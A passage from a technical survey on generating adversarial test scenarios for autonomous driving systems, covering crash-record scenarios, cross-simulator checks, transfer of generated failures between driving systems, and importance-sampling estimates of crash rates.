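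These opinions come from practitioners at one company, who gave them in a workshop after hearing a summary of each method, without using the tools on their own system. The criticism of MORLOT is still plausible, because a long list of tiny changes to throttle, steering and fog doesn't explain why the car crashed.

Starting from recorded failures can solve part of this problem. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used crash reports that companies operating automated vehicles had filed with NHTSA. They began with 2,295 crashes, removed those with redacted descriptions, and kept only those where both vehicles were going straight or turning left or right. That left 235, of which 214 happened at intersections. They sorted these into 20 groups and generated one scenario for each.

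A language model first rewrote a crash description so that the simulator could reproduce the crash. It then chose the road, speeds and starting positions, and adjusted them after a trial run to bring the vehicles closer together. The tested system was a simple car-following rule in MetaDrive. Every scenario came with a short account of what was supposed to happen, which makes the result much easier to interpret.

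In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the road type, vehicle movements and presence of roadworks all matched the intended ones. However, the model can change or invent details. For one group, the records contained no useful description, so the model made up a plausible crash. In two of the accounts that Parashar and Fan reprint, a vehicle drives straight ahead although the data for that group has it turning left.

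Four scenarios, all with roadworks, ended in a collision before any adjustment. In one, the model had added the roadworks by mistake. That collision may still show a real weakness of the tested system, but the crash records don't support the scenario.

A crash record shows that a type of crash has happened, but not that it happened at the simulated speeds and gaps. The adjustment step makes those speeds and gaps less typical because it searches for closer encounters. The records also can't reveal failures that no company has reported yet. A team could use them to choose realistic starting scenarios and let a reinforcement learner vary the traffic, but would then have to check the results for realism again.

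### Does it happen in another simulator?

A failure can repeat perfectly and still depend on how one simulator models tyres or cameras. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested the same pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A car drove along a straight street while a pedestrian crossed from the right. An evolutionary search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. A run counted as a safety violation if the system failed to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit her.

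The search found dangerous scenarios in both simulators, but the results led to different conclusions about when the system fails. The only consistent finding was that violations were likely when the car travelled faster than 72 kilometres per hour. When Borg and colleagues ran scenarios from one simulator in the other, the violations and the movements of the car and pedestrian differed notably. They had simplified the scene to make the two versions as similar as possible, so more complicated scenes could differ even more. The system also lost about a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC, so they ran each scenario there 20 times and used the most common result.

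They recommend testing in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) takes a similar approach, on the expectation that results are more reliable when two simulators agree. This is reasonable if the simulators have different faults, but two simulators that both make wet roads too grippy can give the same wrong result.

Running every scenario twice takes a lot of computing time. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) first ran a sample of scenarios in both a fast simulator and an accurate one, and trained a model to predict whether the two would agree on a new scenario. An evolutionary search then used the fast simulator where the model confidently predicted agreement, and the accurate one everywhere else. Using the fast simulator where the two disagree would make the search waste time on failures that occur only in that simulator,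 or miss failures that occur only in the accurate one.

The experiments covered two driving systems in three situations: a crossing pedestrian, a car cutting in and a lane change on a highway. On average, the method found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the accurate simulator as a search that used only that simulator, with 31% fewer runs of it. It also did better than choosing between the simulators at random, so the predictions helped. A team would also have to count the initial paired runs, and the time saved depends on how much faster the other simulator is. In these experiments it was between 1.8 and 4 times as fast.

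A high agreement rate between two simulators isn't enough reason to trust the failures they find. Suppose a fast simulator and a more accurate one run the same 1,000 scenarios, and 20 fail in each, but only 5 fail in both. The simulators agree on 970 scenarios, or 97%, yet three-quarters of the fast simulator's failures don't occur in the more accurate one.

### Carrying failures to an expensive simulator

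A failure that disappears may have a close relative that doesn't. If the car brakes slightly earlier in the accurate simulator, for example, the pedestrian may only need to step out a moment later. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for such relatives with the backward algorithm, which trains a generator from a single recorded example:

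1. Adaptive stress testing finds a collision in the cheap simulator.
2. The testers convert the recorded disturbances to suit the accurate simulator. If it takes five time steps for each step of the cheap one, they repeat each disturbance five times.
3. Training in the accurate simulator starts ten steps before the end of the recorded run. The generator only has to learn how to cause a failure from there, and it may depart from the recording.
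4. Whenever a batch of episodes includes a failure, the starting point moves four steps earlier. It also moves earlier if a set number of training rounds produces no failure.
5. If the starting point moves five times in a row without a failure, the algorithm rejects the recording as spurious. Otherwise, training continues until the generator starts from the beginning of the scenario.

The first episodes are very short, so rejecting a spurious failure often takes little simulation time. However, the method needs a simulator that can start from the middle of a run.

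Koren and colleagues tested the method on their crosswalk example with four pairs of simulators. The table gives the number of simulation steps needed to find a failure. In the fourth column, training started with the neural network from the low-fidelity simulator instead of a new one.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, backward algorithm | Accurate steps, with the earlier network | Cheap steps |
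|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 (44%) | 15,230 (34%) | 25,600 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 (28%) | 2,840 (6%) | 57,200 |
| No smoothing of sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 (42%) | 2,750 (6%) | 112,000 |
| Much simpler perception | 135,000 | 6,330 (5%) | Not possible | 100,000 |

Without the smoothing of sensor readings, and with a new network, the method saved 26,200 steps in the accurate simulator but used 112,000 in the less accurate one. It therefore saves computation only if a less accurate step takes less than about 23% of the computation of an accurate one. Even the accurate simulators were fairly simple research programs, and the table gives only one result for each method, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

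In a further trial, Koren and colleagues used DriveSim, an industrial simulator from NVIDIA. After 265,450 steps in a low-fidelity simulator, the method found a failure in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours. They didn't run a direct search in DriveSim, but at the same pace 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours. The tested system was still the simple crosswalk car, so the trial shows that the method can run on an industrial simulator but doesn't show how well it works on an industrial driving system.

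They don't report how many of the failures found with little compute the algorithm rejected, so we can't tell from the study what share of failures typically carries over. A rejection also doesn't prove that a failure was spurious. In some trials not included in the table, training with the earlier network found no failure, but training with a new network found one in the same case. They suggest trying the earlier network first and starting again with a new one if that fails.

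The method can also miss failures that exist only in the accurate simulator, because it searches near failures found in the less accurate one. Koren and colleagues accept this when the aim is to find a likely and instructive failure, but warn that it could lead to seriously underestimating the total probability of failure.

### Which failure mode does it belong to?

The remaining failures need sorting by cause, which may not match how they look. In Parashar and Fan's study, one of the four roadworks collisions happened at an intersection and the other three on highways. The researchers noticed that the tested car often hit small obstacles such as cones, which it reacted to less than it did to vehicles. One fix might therefore prevent all four collisions, although a program that sorts by road type would put them in two groups.

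To find the cause, testers can change one part of the scenario at a time and see whether the failure remains. If the car still hits the cones without the rain or the other vehicle, neither caused the crash. Delta debugging automates this by removing parts of a failing test until only those needed for the failure are left.

Flakiness can also mislead testers during this process. Suppose a crash happens in 30% of runs and the testers remove the rain. Even if the rain made no difference, the next run has a 70% chance of ending without a crash, so a single safe run is weak evidence that the rain caused the crash. Ten safe runs in a row would be stronger evidence, because they would happen only about 3% of the time if the rain made no difference.

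## Testing whether the generator has overfitted to one system

A failure can pass every check in the previous section and still happen to only one system. If an accurate simulator reproduces a crash that a competent driver would have avoided, the tested car has a real fault, but other cars may not share it. To find out, testers have to run the same scenarios on other systems and also know how those systems behave in ordinary traffic.

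### How a generator comes to fit one system

A generator can learn to time events in a way that defeats one particular controller. Suppose car A drives at 20 metres per second, makes a new plan every 0.5 seconds, and needs 25 metres to stop once it starts braking. A pedestrian steps out 32 metres ahead. If she steps out just after A has made a plan, A travels another 10 metres before it reacts, so it needs 35 metres to stop and hits her. If she steps out at a random moment, A hits her only 30% of the time. Car B has the same speed and brakes but makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, so it never needs more than 27 metres and always stops in time.

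If every episode starts with A's clock at zero, the right moment always comes the same number of steps after the start, so the generator will learn it by trial and error even without access to the clock. Testers can check for this without a second system by starting A's clock at a random point in its cycle in each episode. If the collision rate falls from 100% to 30%, most of the generator's success came from the timing.

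A generator also tends to stay with the first weakness it finds, as the earlier example of the three failure modes showed, so whether its scenarios transfer may depend on luck early in training. For example, a tester might train five generators against A. Three settle on a weakness that B shares, and 80% of their scenarios also make B fail. The other two settle on a weakness specific to A, and none of their scenarios make B fail. The average transfer rate is 48%, but a tester who trained only one generator would measure either 80% or 0%.

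The third mechanism involves how testers reuse scenarios. A recorded trajectory depends on the tested car being in a certain place at a certain time. Suppose another car merges 12 metres ahead of A after four seconds. A car that drives 2 metres per second slower than A will be 8 metres further back by then, so it has a comfortable gap of 20 metres and passes without facing a close merge. A car that drives 3 metres per second faster than A will be level with the merging car, and fails because that car drives into its side.

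### Recorded scenarios and live generators

To avoid this problem, testers can run the trained generator live against the new system. The generator observes where the new car is and can delay the merge or speed up to keep the gap at 12 metres. This works only if the generator is a policy that reacts to the current state. A fixed list of movements or random seeds is a recording that can't adjust to the new car, even if a learning algorithm found it.

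Ding and colleagues describe trajectories as less flexible than policies but easier to control. A recorded trajectory exposes every system to the same movements by other road users and lets engineers replay a crash exactly, whereas a live generator produces a different scenario for each system. The generator may also perform badly against a new car because that car's behaviour creates situations that were absent from the generator's training.

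Training a new generator against the second system, B, gives a third result. Together, the three results help explain why scenarios found against the first system, A, don't make B fail.

| Recording from A | A's generator, live | New generator trained on B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few failures | Many | Many | B shares the weakness, but the recording no longer creates the situation |
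| Few | Few | Many | B has other weaknesses, or A's generator can't adapt to B |
| Few | Few | Few | B copes with everything this kind of generator can do, or training failed |
| Many | Many | Many | The scenarios defeat both systems, so check that the crashes were avoidable |

### Building a transfer table

With several systems available, a team can measure transfer in every direction:

1. Train a generator against each system, with the same budget and starting situations. Repeat the training a few times.
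2. Rerun each set of scenarios on the system it was made for. Some failures will be flukes, and leaving them in would exaggerate how much worse each system does on its own set.
3. Run every set on every system, both as recordings and with the generator live.
4. Run every system on the original scenes and on scenes with random changes.
5. Put the results in a table, with a row for each set and a column for each tested system.

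The table should be read down the columns. Each column shows one system facing different sets, so differences in how well the systems drive don't affect the comparison. Let R_ij be the failure rate of system j on the set made for system i, and R_0j its failure rate on the original scenes. The share of the effect that transfers from i to j is

(R_ij − R_0j) / (R_jj − R_0j)

If a system fails in 10% of the original scenes, 30% of its own set and 15% of another system's set, the share of the effect that transfers is (15 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 25%. A tester who left out the original scenes would compare 15% with 30% and might conclude that half the effect had transferred. The share can be negative if the other system's set is easier than the original scenes, and it means little when a system's own set barely changes its failure rate.

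Testing four systems on 400 scenes each takes 12,800 runs for the main part of the table, half with recordings and half with live generators, and 3,200 for the two comparison rows. Repeating each run ten times to account for flakiness brings the total to 160,000. Training learned generators may take more compute than these runs, but the larger obstacle for most teams is getting access to competitors' systems.

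### A worked example: AdvSim

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) includes a table of this kind for four driving systems. Its method takes a recorded traffic scene, changes the path of one nearby vehicle, and simulates what the tested car's laser scanner would have measured. It chooses the changes with Bayesian optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, using a statistical model of earlier results to decide what to try next. It tests 75 changes per scene and keeps the one the tested car handles worst.

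The new path must not cause a collision with any other road user or with the human driver following the recorded path, so the recorded path remains a way through the scene. The four systems are an imitation learner (IL), which predicts the car's future positions directly from sensor data and a map; two end-to-end planners, NMP and P3; and a modular system, PLT.

The table gives the distance, presumably in metres, between each system's planned position after five seconds and the human driver's actual position at that time. The first row comes from the original scenes.

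| Scenarios made for | PLT tested | P3 tested | IL tested | NMP tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system (original scenes) | 5.10 | 4.74 | 8.74 | 9.31 |
| PLT | **7.32** | 5.19 | 8.00 | 9.91 |
| P3 | 5.23 | **6.63** | 8.37 | 10.76 |
| IL | 5.20 | 5.15 | **10.77** | 10.52 |
| NMP | 5.21 | 5.11 | 8.41 | **13.24** |

Each system strays furthest from the human's path in the scenarios made for it. PLT's distance from that path is 7.32 in its own set, 40% more than the roughly 5.2 in the other three. Reading along PLT's row instead of down its column would hide this increase, because the row compares different systems, and IL and NMP stray further than PLT in any traffic.

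Compared with the original scenes, PLT's own set increases its distance from the human's path by 2.22, while the other systems' sets increase it by 0.10 to 0.13, so only about 5% of the effect transfers. For NMP and P3, the average share that transfers is between 20% and 30%. IL stays closer to the human's path in the other systems' sets than in the original scenes.

Distance from a human's path is an odd measure of failure, though, because a car that brakes early for the altered vehicle ends up far from where the human was but may be safe. The search also rewarded this distance, along with collisions, so each system's own set contains the changes that increased the distance most out of 75 attempts.

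Wang and colleagues also report how often each system's plan led to a collision within five seconds:

| Scenarios made for | PLT tested | P3 tested | IL tested | NMP tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system (original scenes) | 12.1% | 8.5% | 20.4% | 14.5% |
| PLT | **31.6%** | 13.1% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| P3 | 22.2% | **32.0%** | **26.4%** | 24.2% |
| IL | 9.5% | 6.8% | 25.2% | 17.1% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 14.0% | 24.9% | **42.2%** |

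Three of the four systems again do worst in their own set, by a wide margin. IL does slightly worse in P3's set than in its own, but with 409 scenes a difference of 1.2 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The scenarios made for IL hardly transfer. PLT and P3 had slightly fewer collisions in them than in the original scenes.

P3's scenarios transfer more of the effect on collision rate than of the effect on distance. They raise PLT's collision rate by 10.1 points, which is 52% of the 19.5-point rise from PLT's own set, but they transfer only 6% of the effect on distance. A tester who looked only at distance would have missed the rise in collisions. One explanation for the difference is that PLT often kept to roughly its usual plan while the altered vehicle moved into its way.

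Wang and colleagues suggest that P3's scenarios transfer best because P3 is the most robust system. This is plausible, because a change that defeats a robust system may well defeat a weaker one. PLT also uses the same neural-network backbone as P3, so the two may share some perception errors. But shared errors can't be the whole explanation, because only 20% of the effect transfers from PLT to P3. Four systems are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

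All these results come from an open-loop test. Each system sees one second of sensor data and plans the next five seconds, and the simulator checks whether that plan leads to a collision. The system can't change its plan when the altered vehicle begins to merge, and the altered vehicle can't react either. The table therefore doesn't measure what happens when two cars respond differently and end up in different places. I expect replayed scenarios to transfer less in a closed-loop test, but AdvSim provides no evidence on this.

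It's also unclear whether reinforcement learning would overfit more or less than AdvSim. A trained policy may spend thousands of episodes on one system, giving it more chances to learn that system's quirks than AdvSim gets in 75 attempts. But the policy has to work from many starting situations, whereas AdvSim can find a separate trick for each scene.

### Claims that generators do or don't transfer

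Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, say that reinforcement-learning generators have limited transferability. They describe methods based on optimisation and sampling, such as AdvSim, as transferable. They make both claims while reviewing earlier work and don't measure transfer. The table in the AdvSim paper is hard to reconcile with the second claim.

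The main experiments include related figures on how often several methods caused a collision with a car that repeats its recorded path, and with a car controlled by a trained policy.

| Method | Type | Collisions, recorded path | Collisions, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | Sampling | 94.85% | 30.33% |
| AdvTrajOpt | Optimisation | 70.46% | 19.40% |
| GOOSE | Reinforcement learning | 36.07% | 12.46% |

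GOOSE kept about 35% of its success rate, CAT 32% and AdvTrajOpt 28%, so reinforcement learning didn't lose more than the other methods. However, Nie and colleagues don't make clear whether each method generated new scenarios for the second car. If it did, the figures show only that a car is harder to hit when it can brake.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide most of the evidence for transfer in *Challenger*. Their method changes the path of one vehicle in a recorded scene and then produces realistic video from the tested car's six cameras. They tested four end-to-end driving models and report that a substantial portion of the scenes that made one model fail also made others fail.

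Challenger's search scores each path for staying on the road, avoiding collisions and getting close to the tested car's recorded position. The search never interacts with a driving model, so it can't adapt to a model's timing. In the transfer experiment, Xu and colleagues ran one model on the finished scenes, kept those in which it failed, and then ran the other three models on them. Overfitting could enter only through this selection, so we can learn little from the result about a generator trained against one system.

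Their definition of a failure was also generous. A scene counted as a failure if any plan the model made during it hit any object. The recorded scenes last 20 seconds and have about two test moments per second (an average of 39 per scene in Challenger's published dataset), and the model produces a new three-second plan at each one. One model could hit the altered vehicle near the start, another could hit something else near the end, and the scene would still count as a transferred failure.

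Each scene has 39 test moments, so even a low collision rate per moment can produce a collision in many scenes. In that dataset, the four models' average collision rates ranged from about 1% to 7% of test moments. If collisions were independent, between 33% and 94% of scenes would contain at least one. The true percentages are probably lower, because a car in trouble at one moment is often still in trouble half a second later. Even so, a model could fail in many of the selected scenes simply because it fails in many of Challenger's scenes.

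Xu and colleagues give collision rates per test moment, but not how often each model fails per scene when the scenes are unselected. That rate is needed for comparison. Suppose model B fails in 60% of the scenes in which model A failed. If B also fails in 50% of all scenes, it is only 1.2 times as likely to fail in the scenes where A failed as in scenes overall. If B fails in 10% of all scenes, it is 6 times as likely, which would be strong evidence that the two models share a weakness.

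Another of their results is better evidence of shared weaknesses. They built a dataset from the scenes that Challenger's own score ranked highest, without using any driving model. The average collision rate rose for all four models, from between 0.1% and 0.3% on the original data to between 1% and 7%. Some of this increase may come from the models' common training data. In one example, a model called UniAD wrongly predicted that a vehicle in the right-hand lane would turn right. Xu and colleagues think it learned this from the training data, where vehicles in that lane usually do turn. The other models were trained on the same recordings and may make the same mistake, but a model trained on other data might not.

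AdvSim and Challenger don't really contradict each other. AdvSim searches for the change that most disturbs one system, and much of the effect disappears on other systems. Challenger searches for vehicles that come uncomfortably close, which is difficult for all four models. The search objective therefore probably affects transfer more than the choice of algorithm does.

### Training against several systems

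One remedy is to train a single generator against several systems and reward it for their average failure rate, but this can still favour a weakness found in only one system. Suppose one type of scenario always makes system A fail but never B or C, while another makes each of the three fail 30% of the time. The average failure rates are 33% and 30%, so the generator would learn to produce the first type. If the reward were the lowest of the three failure rates, the two types would score 0% and 30%, and the generator would learn to produce the second type, which exposes a weakness shared by all three systems.

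Running each scenario on three systems triples the simulation time. Rewarding the generator based on the lowest failure rate among them also makes learning harder, because a new generator may get no reward until it can make every system fail at least occasionally. This reward also ignores failures that happen to only one system, even serious ones. Testers who estimate failure rates sometimes use mixtures of surrogates for a similar purpose.

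A live generator can also get around this remedy by identifying, from a car's first few movements, which system is driving it, and then using a different strategy against each system. It would then do well against all three training systems without having found any weakness that they share.

Holding one system out of training would expose this overfitting. With four systems, the team would train a generator on three, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each system has been held out once. That takes four training runs instead of one. If the team used the held-out system to choose settings or decide when to stop training, the generator could overfit to it indirectly. The held-out system also has to differ enough from the training systems. PLT and P3 share a backbone, so for a generator trained on one, the other would be an easier test than a competitor's product.

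### Leaving the execution to a controller

A generator can choose a manoeuvre such as "merge 12 metres ahead" and leave an ordinary controller to carry it out, instead of choosing a vehicle's acceleration and steering ten times a second. The controller adjusts to the tested car's speed, so the merge still happens 12 metres ahead when a slower car takes the test. The generator also can no longer weave along the lane marking every 0.4 seconds, which is what defeated car A in the first section. The adversary trained by Doreste and colleagues chose among five manoeuvres, so it had some of these properties.

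The search can then no longer find failures that depend on fine timing, some of which are real. For example, a cyclist who wobbles near the edge of a lane might reset the same timer in A's software. The controller can also fail to carry out a difficult manoeuvre, so that the tested car passes because of the controller's limits. A team can reduce this risk by recording the gap the merging car achieved and leaving out runs that missed the target.

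This approach doesn't remove overfitting entirely. If A has trouble only with vehicles that merge from the left 12 metres ahead, a generator can learn that merge as easily as it can learn a weave. But engineers can read "merge from the left, 12 metres ahead" and judge whether other cars are likely to have the same problem.

### Test agents that survive a change to the system

The second system is often the next version of the first. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, consider a company that tests every software change before accepting it. These tests have to be quick, but training a generator took nearly two hours in one of their examples, where a car tries to make the adaptive cruise control of the car behind it fail. Replaying recorded failures is quick, but the recordings may no longer make the system fail after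 a change. Qin and colleagues propose keeping the trained generator and running it live against each new version.

They prove that a failure survives if the new version behaves similarly enough. The proof uses the robustness score described earlier, which measures by how much a run meets or violates a requirement. Suppose the requirement is a distance of at least 4.7 metres between the front bumpers of two cars, and in the old version the distance falls to 3.7. The violation has a margin τ of 1 metre. Now suppose that, for the same actions by the test agent, every relevant quantity in the new version stays within ε of its old value. If ε is 0.5 metres, the distance is at most 4.2 metres and the new version still fails. In general, the failure survives whenever

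ε < τ

This condition is hard to meet because it concerns the car's behaviour, which even a small code change can alter substantially. In the earlier example, shortening A's delay from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds changes one number, but A then brakes when it previously didn't, and its position can soon differ by several metres. A deep violation is more likely than a narrow one to still occur after such a change, so testers who want lasting scenarios have a reason to keep searching after the first near miss.

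The guarantee also doesn't depend on the agent's ability to react. It assumes both versions receive the same actions, so it would also apply to a recording of those actions. Only experiments can show whether a live agent does better than a recording.

Qin and colleagues tested this idea in a simple game in which one agent chases another around a grid. They trained the chaser on a 4-by-4 grid against an opponent that moved two squares at a time, then changed the opponent's speed or the grid size without retraining. The table shows the share of starting positions from which the chaser caught its opponent.

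| Change after training | Trained agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 2.9% |
| Opponent moves 1 square | 67.9% | 7.1% |
| Opponent moves 3 squares | 72.5% | 2.9% |
| Opponent moves 4 squares | 72.5% | 2.9% |
| 5-by-5 grid | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| 10-by-10 grid | 9.3% | 0.3% |

Changing the opponent's speed barely affected the agent's performance, which is encouraging because it changes the tested system. The agent did much worse on the largest grid but still beat the random agent. This shows that training helped, but to show that reacting to the opponent helped, the researchers would have needed to replay the trained agent's recorded moves against the changed opponent. The game is also much simpler than driving, and the opponent's escape rule never changed.

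In the driving examples, the test agents also found failures when starting from speeds and gaps that were not in their training. This is useful to a tester, but it is a different ability from coping with a new braking rule.

### When low transfer isn't a fault

A developer debugging one car wants to find that car's weaknesses, including those no other car has, such as car A's trouble with a pedestrian who steps out just after car A makes a plan. Fitting the generator closely to the tested car makes this search efficient.

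Wang and colleagues retrained PLT on scenarios from AdvSim. PLT's collision rate on the scenarios generated for it fell from 31.6% to 14.3%, and its rate on those generated for the other systems fell by 1.6 to 7.1 percentage points. Scenarios that exploited one system's weaknesses were therefore useful for training that system, and some of the benefit carried over to other scenarios.

Retraining can create the opposite problem, in which the car overfits to the generator. Nie and colleagues trained one car on CAT's scenarios and another on scenarios from a simple rule. The CAT-trained car collided in 30% of CAT's scenarios and 39% of the rule's, while the rule-trained car collided in 35% of CAT's and 29% of the rule's. Each car collided less often in the kind of scenario it had trained on. These gaps are suggestive at best, because results varied by about 4 percentage points between training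 runs. But a developer who retests only with the original generator would miss any such overfitting.

Low transfer becomes a problem when someone uses the scenarios to draw conclusions beyond the system they were generated on. A regulator who wants one set of tests for every manufacturer, or a magazine that ranks cars by how many crashes they avoid, needs scenarios that don't depend on one car's replanning cycle. Transfer also matters somewhat to a developer with a single car, because the car's software will change. A sensible compromise is to keep the highly specific failures as regression tests and judge each new version mainly on scenarios from a fresh search.

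## Estimating a failure rate from generated scenarios

The share of a generator's runs that end in a crash depends on how often the generator creates dangerous situations, so it isn't the car's crash rate.

To estimate a failure rate from these results, testers need to know how likely each scenario is in ordinary traffic and how likely the generator was to produce it. Importance sampling combines these two probabilities.

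### Weighting each failure

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x under the naturalistic distribution, and q(x) the probability that the generator draws it. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × the sum of I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the system failed in test i and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one run in 100,000 on the road, and the generator draws it half the time. Each resulting crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If the car crashes in all 500 cut-ins among 1,000 tests, the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, which is one in 100,000.

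The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, if q(x) is above zero for every scenario that can occur and in which the system can fail. The generator draws a failing scenario with probability q(x), and the estimate weights it by p(x)/q(x), so on average it contributes p(x), its share of the true failure rate. If the generator never draws a failing scenario that can occur, that scenario contributes nothing, and the estimate is too low on average however many tests the team runs.

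This condition rules out many of the generators in earlier sections. A policy that always picks the same manoeuvre in a given state gives every other manoeuvre a q of zero. A search that tries 75 changes and keeps the worst has no simple formula for q. Testers usually can't correct the results afterwards, so they have to build known probabilities into the generator from the start.

The best sampling distribution q would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur naturally. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, and a single test would be enough. But constructing this q requires knowing all the failures and their total probability, so practical methods approximate it using a surrogate for the tested system.

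Long runs can also make the estimate vary more, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose a driver naturally brakes 75% of the time and coasts 25% of the time, while the generator picks each half the time. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. Their average is 1, but the average of their squares, which determines how much the estimate varies, is 1.25. Over 100 independent steps, the average squared weight is 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion. If the generator changes the probabilities at only three steps, the average squared weight is about 2.

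### Changing one driver at a time

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues therefore left most of the traffic unaltered. They first built a simulated highway from recordings of drivers in Michigan. Each second, every vehicle picks one of 33 actions (31 accelerations and a lane change to either side) at random, with probabilities taken from the recordings.

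The generator then looks for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash. For each action a nearby vehicle could take, it multiplies the natural probability by the chance that the action would lead to a crash with the surrogate. The result is the action's criticality. The generator adjusts only the vehicle with the highest total, and only at moments when that total is above a threshold. Its new probabilities are

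q(action) = ε × natural probability + (1 − ε) × share of the total criticality

Suppose a driver has a 0.1% chance of cutting in and a 1% chance of braking hard. The surrogate would crash in 20% of the cut-ins and 0.5% of the hard-braking cases. The criticalities are 0.0002 and 0.00005, so the cut-in accounts for 80% of the total. With ε at 0.5, the generator cuts in about 40% of the time, and the ratio for that step is 0.001/0.4, or 0.0025.

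The natural share, ε, keeps the estimate unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong, because any action that can happen on the simulated highway can still happen in the test. It also limits the ratio at each adjusted step to 1/ε. These limits multiply across steps, so with ε at 0.1 and five adjusted steps, a single run could have a weight of up to 100,000.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars, one built from standard traffic models and one trained by deep reinforcement learning. The surrogate came from the same family of traffic models as the first car. They counted the tests needed for the half-width of the 90% confidence interval to fall to 30% of the estimate. The first car needed 44 million tests in natural traffic and 87,000 in generated scenarios, while the second needed 141 million and 23,000. The generator adjusted fewer than 2% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres.

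The second car crashed in 4.6% of its 400-metre tests. After weighting, its estimated crash rate in natural traffic was one per 1.54 million miles, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per test, so the unweighted rate was nearly 300,000 times too high.

### Training only on critical moments

The 2021 method used a fixed formula to set the probability that the adjusted driver would do something dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to set that probability, but still used a criticality measure to choose the vehicle and its manoeuvre.

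Ordinary deep reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because crashes are rare. At most time steps, no action by the other drivers changes the chance of a crash. The policy updates from these steps average zero, but in any one batch of runs they are random noise that hides the few useful updates.

Dense reinforcement learning removes the uncritical steps from the training data and joins the remaining ones. In one generated crash, a vehicle cuts in and makes the tested car brake. Another vehicle changes lanes 2.8 seconds later and causes a crash. The 28 steps in between are uncritical, so the algorithm deletes them, and the effect of the crash passes directly back to the cut-in.

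A step is strictly uncritical only if every available action leaves the expected outcome unchanged. To identify such steps in practice, Feng and colleagues use an approximate upper bound on the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. They prove that deleting uncritical steps leaves the average update unchanged. They also show that the update's variance falls at least in proportion to the share of steps removed, if critical and uncritical steps produce equally noisy updates. They consider this assumption valid early in training, when the network and its value estimates are still random.

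The first test of the idea was a simpler task with a reward of 20 for every crash. The network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car. The dense method discarded 80.5% of episodes completely and 99.3% of all steps, and learned to raise the crash rate. The same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

### A reward based on variance

A reward for crashes would be wrong for estimating a rate, since the generator would produce whichever crash was easiest. Feng and colleagues instead derived the reward from the variance of the estimate. If the generator draws scenarios from q, the variance of one weighted result is

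E[I(x) × (p(x)/q(x))²] − (failure rate)²

The failure rate doesn't depend on the generator, so training only has to reduce the first term. The training runs come from a separate policy with probabilities b(x), which adds a correction of p(x)/b(x) in place of one of the two ratios. The reward for a run is therefore

−(p(x)/q(x)) × (p(x)/b(x)) if the car crashes, and 0 if it doesn't

The first ratio is the weight the crash would have in the final estimate. Suppose a crash has a natural probability of one in a million. If the generator produces it once in 1,000 runs, its weight is 0.001. If it does so only once in 10 million runs, the weight is 10 and the penalty is 10,000 times larger. The network can reduce the penalty by making this crash more common, but that makes other scenarios less common, so it has to balance them.

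On-policy training, the usual approach, is dangerous here because the network learns from runs that it generates itself, and a run without a crash gets a reward of 0, the highest possible. If the network makes a crash so unlikely that it disappears from the training data, the penalty disappears too. Feng and colleagues warn that the network can learn to hide crashes that are difficult to evaluate.

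In the experiment, the crash rate rose during on-policy training, which looked like progress, but the finished generator underestimated the car's true crash rate. Collecting all the training data with a fixed policy solved the problem. This policy chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments and otherwise followed natural behaviour. The network trained on this data reproduced the crash rate found in natural traffic.

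### How close the estimates came

The basic experiment used a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. For the first car model, AV-I, the trained generator needed an average of 9.1 × 10⁴ tests to reach the same 30% precision, compared with 1.9 × 10⁸ in natural traffic. Longer drives and a model of a German roundabout gave similar reductions.

| Environment | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with the trained generator | Reduction |
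|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Two lanes, 4 km | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 times |
| Three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

These counts don't include the runs used for training, which took place on a 500-core computing cluster.

In the 400-metre test, the raw crash rate was 3.21 × 10⁻³, while the rate in natural traffic was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, so each generated crash counted on average as about 1/20,000 of a crash. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash and the distribution of impact speeds matched natural traffic within the experiment's precision.

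Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in natural traffic, which at this rate contain only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark's 90% confidence interval is about ±27%. A failure mode responsible for 1% of crashes would probably not have appeared in the benchmark, so one couldn't tell from the comparison whether the generator had missed it.

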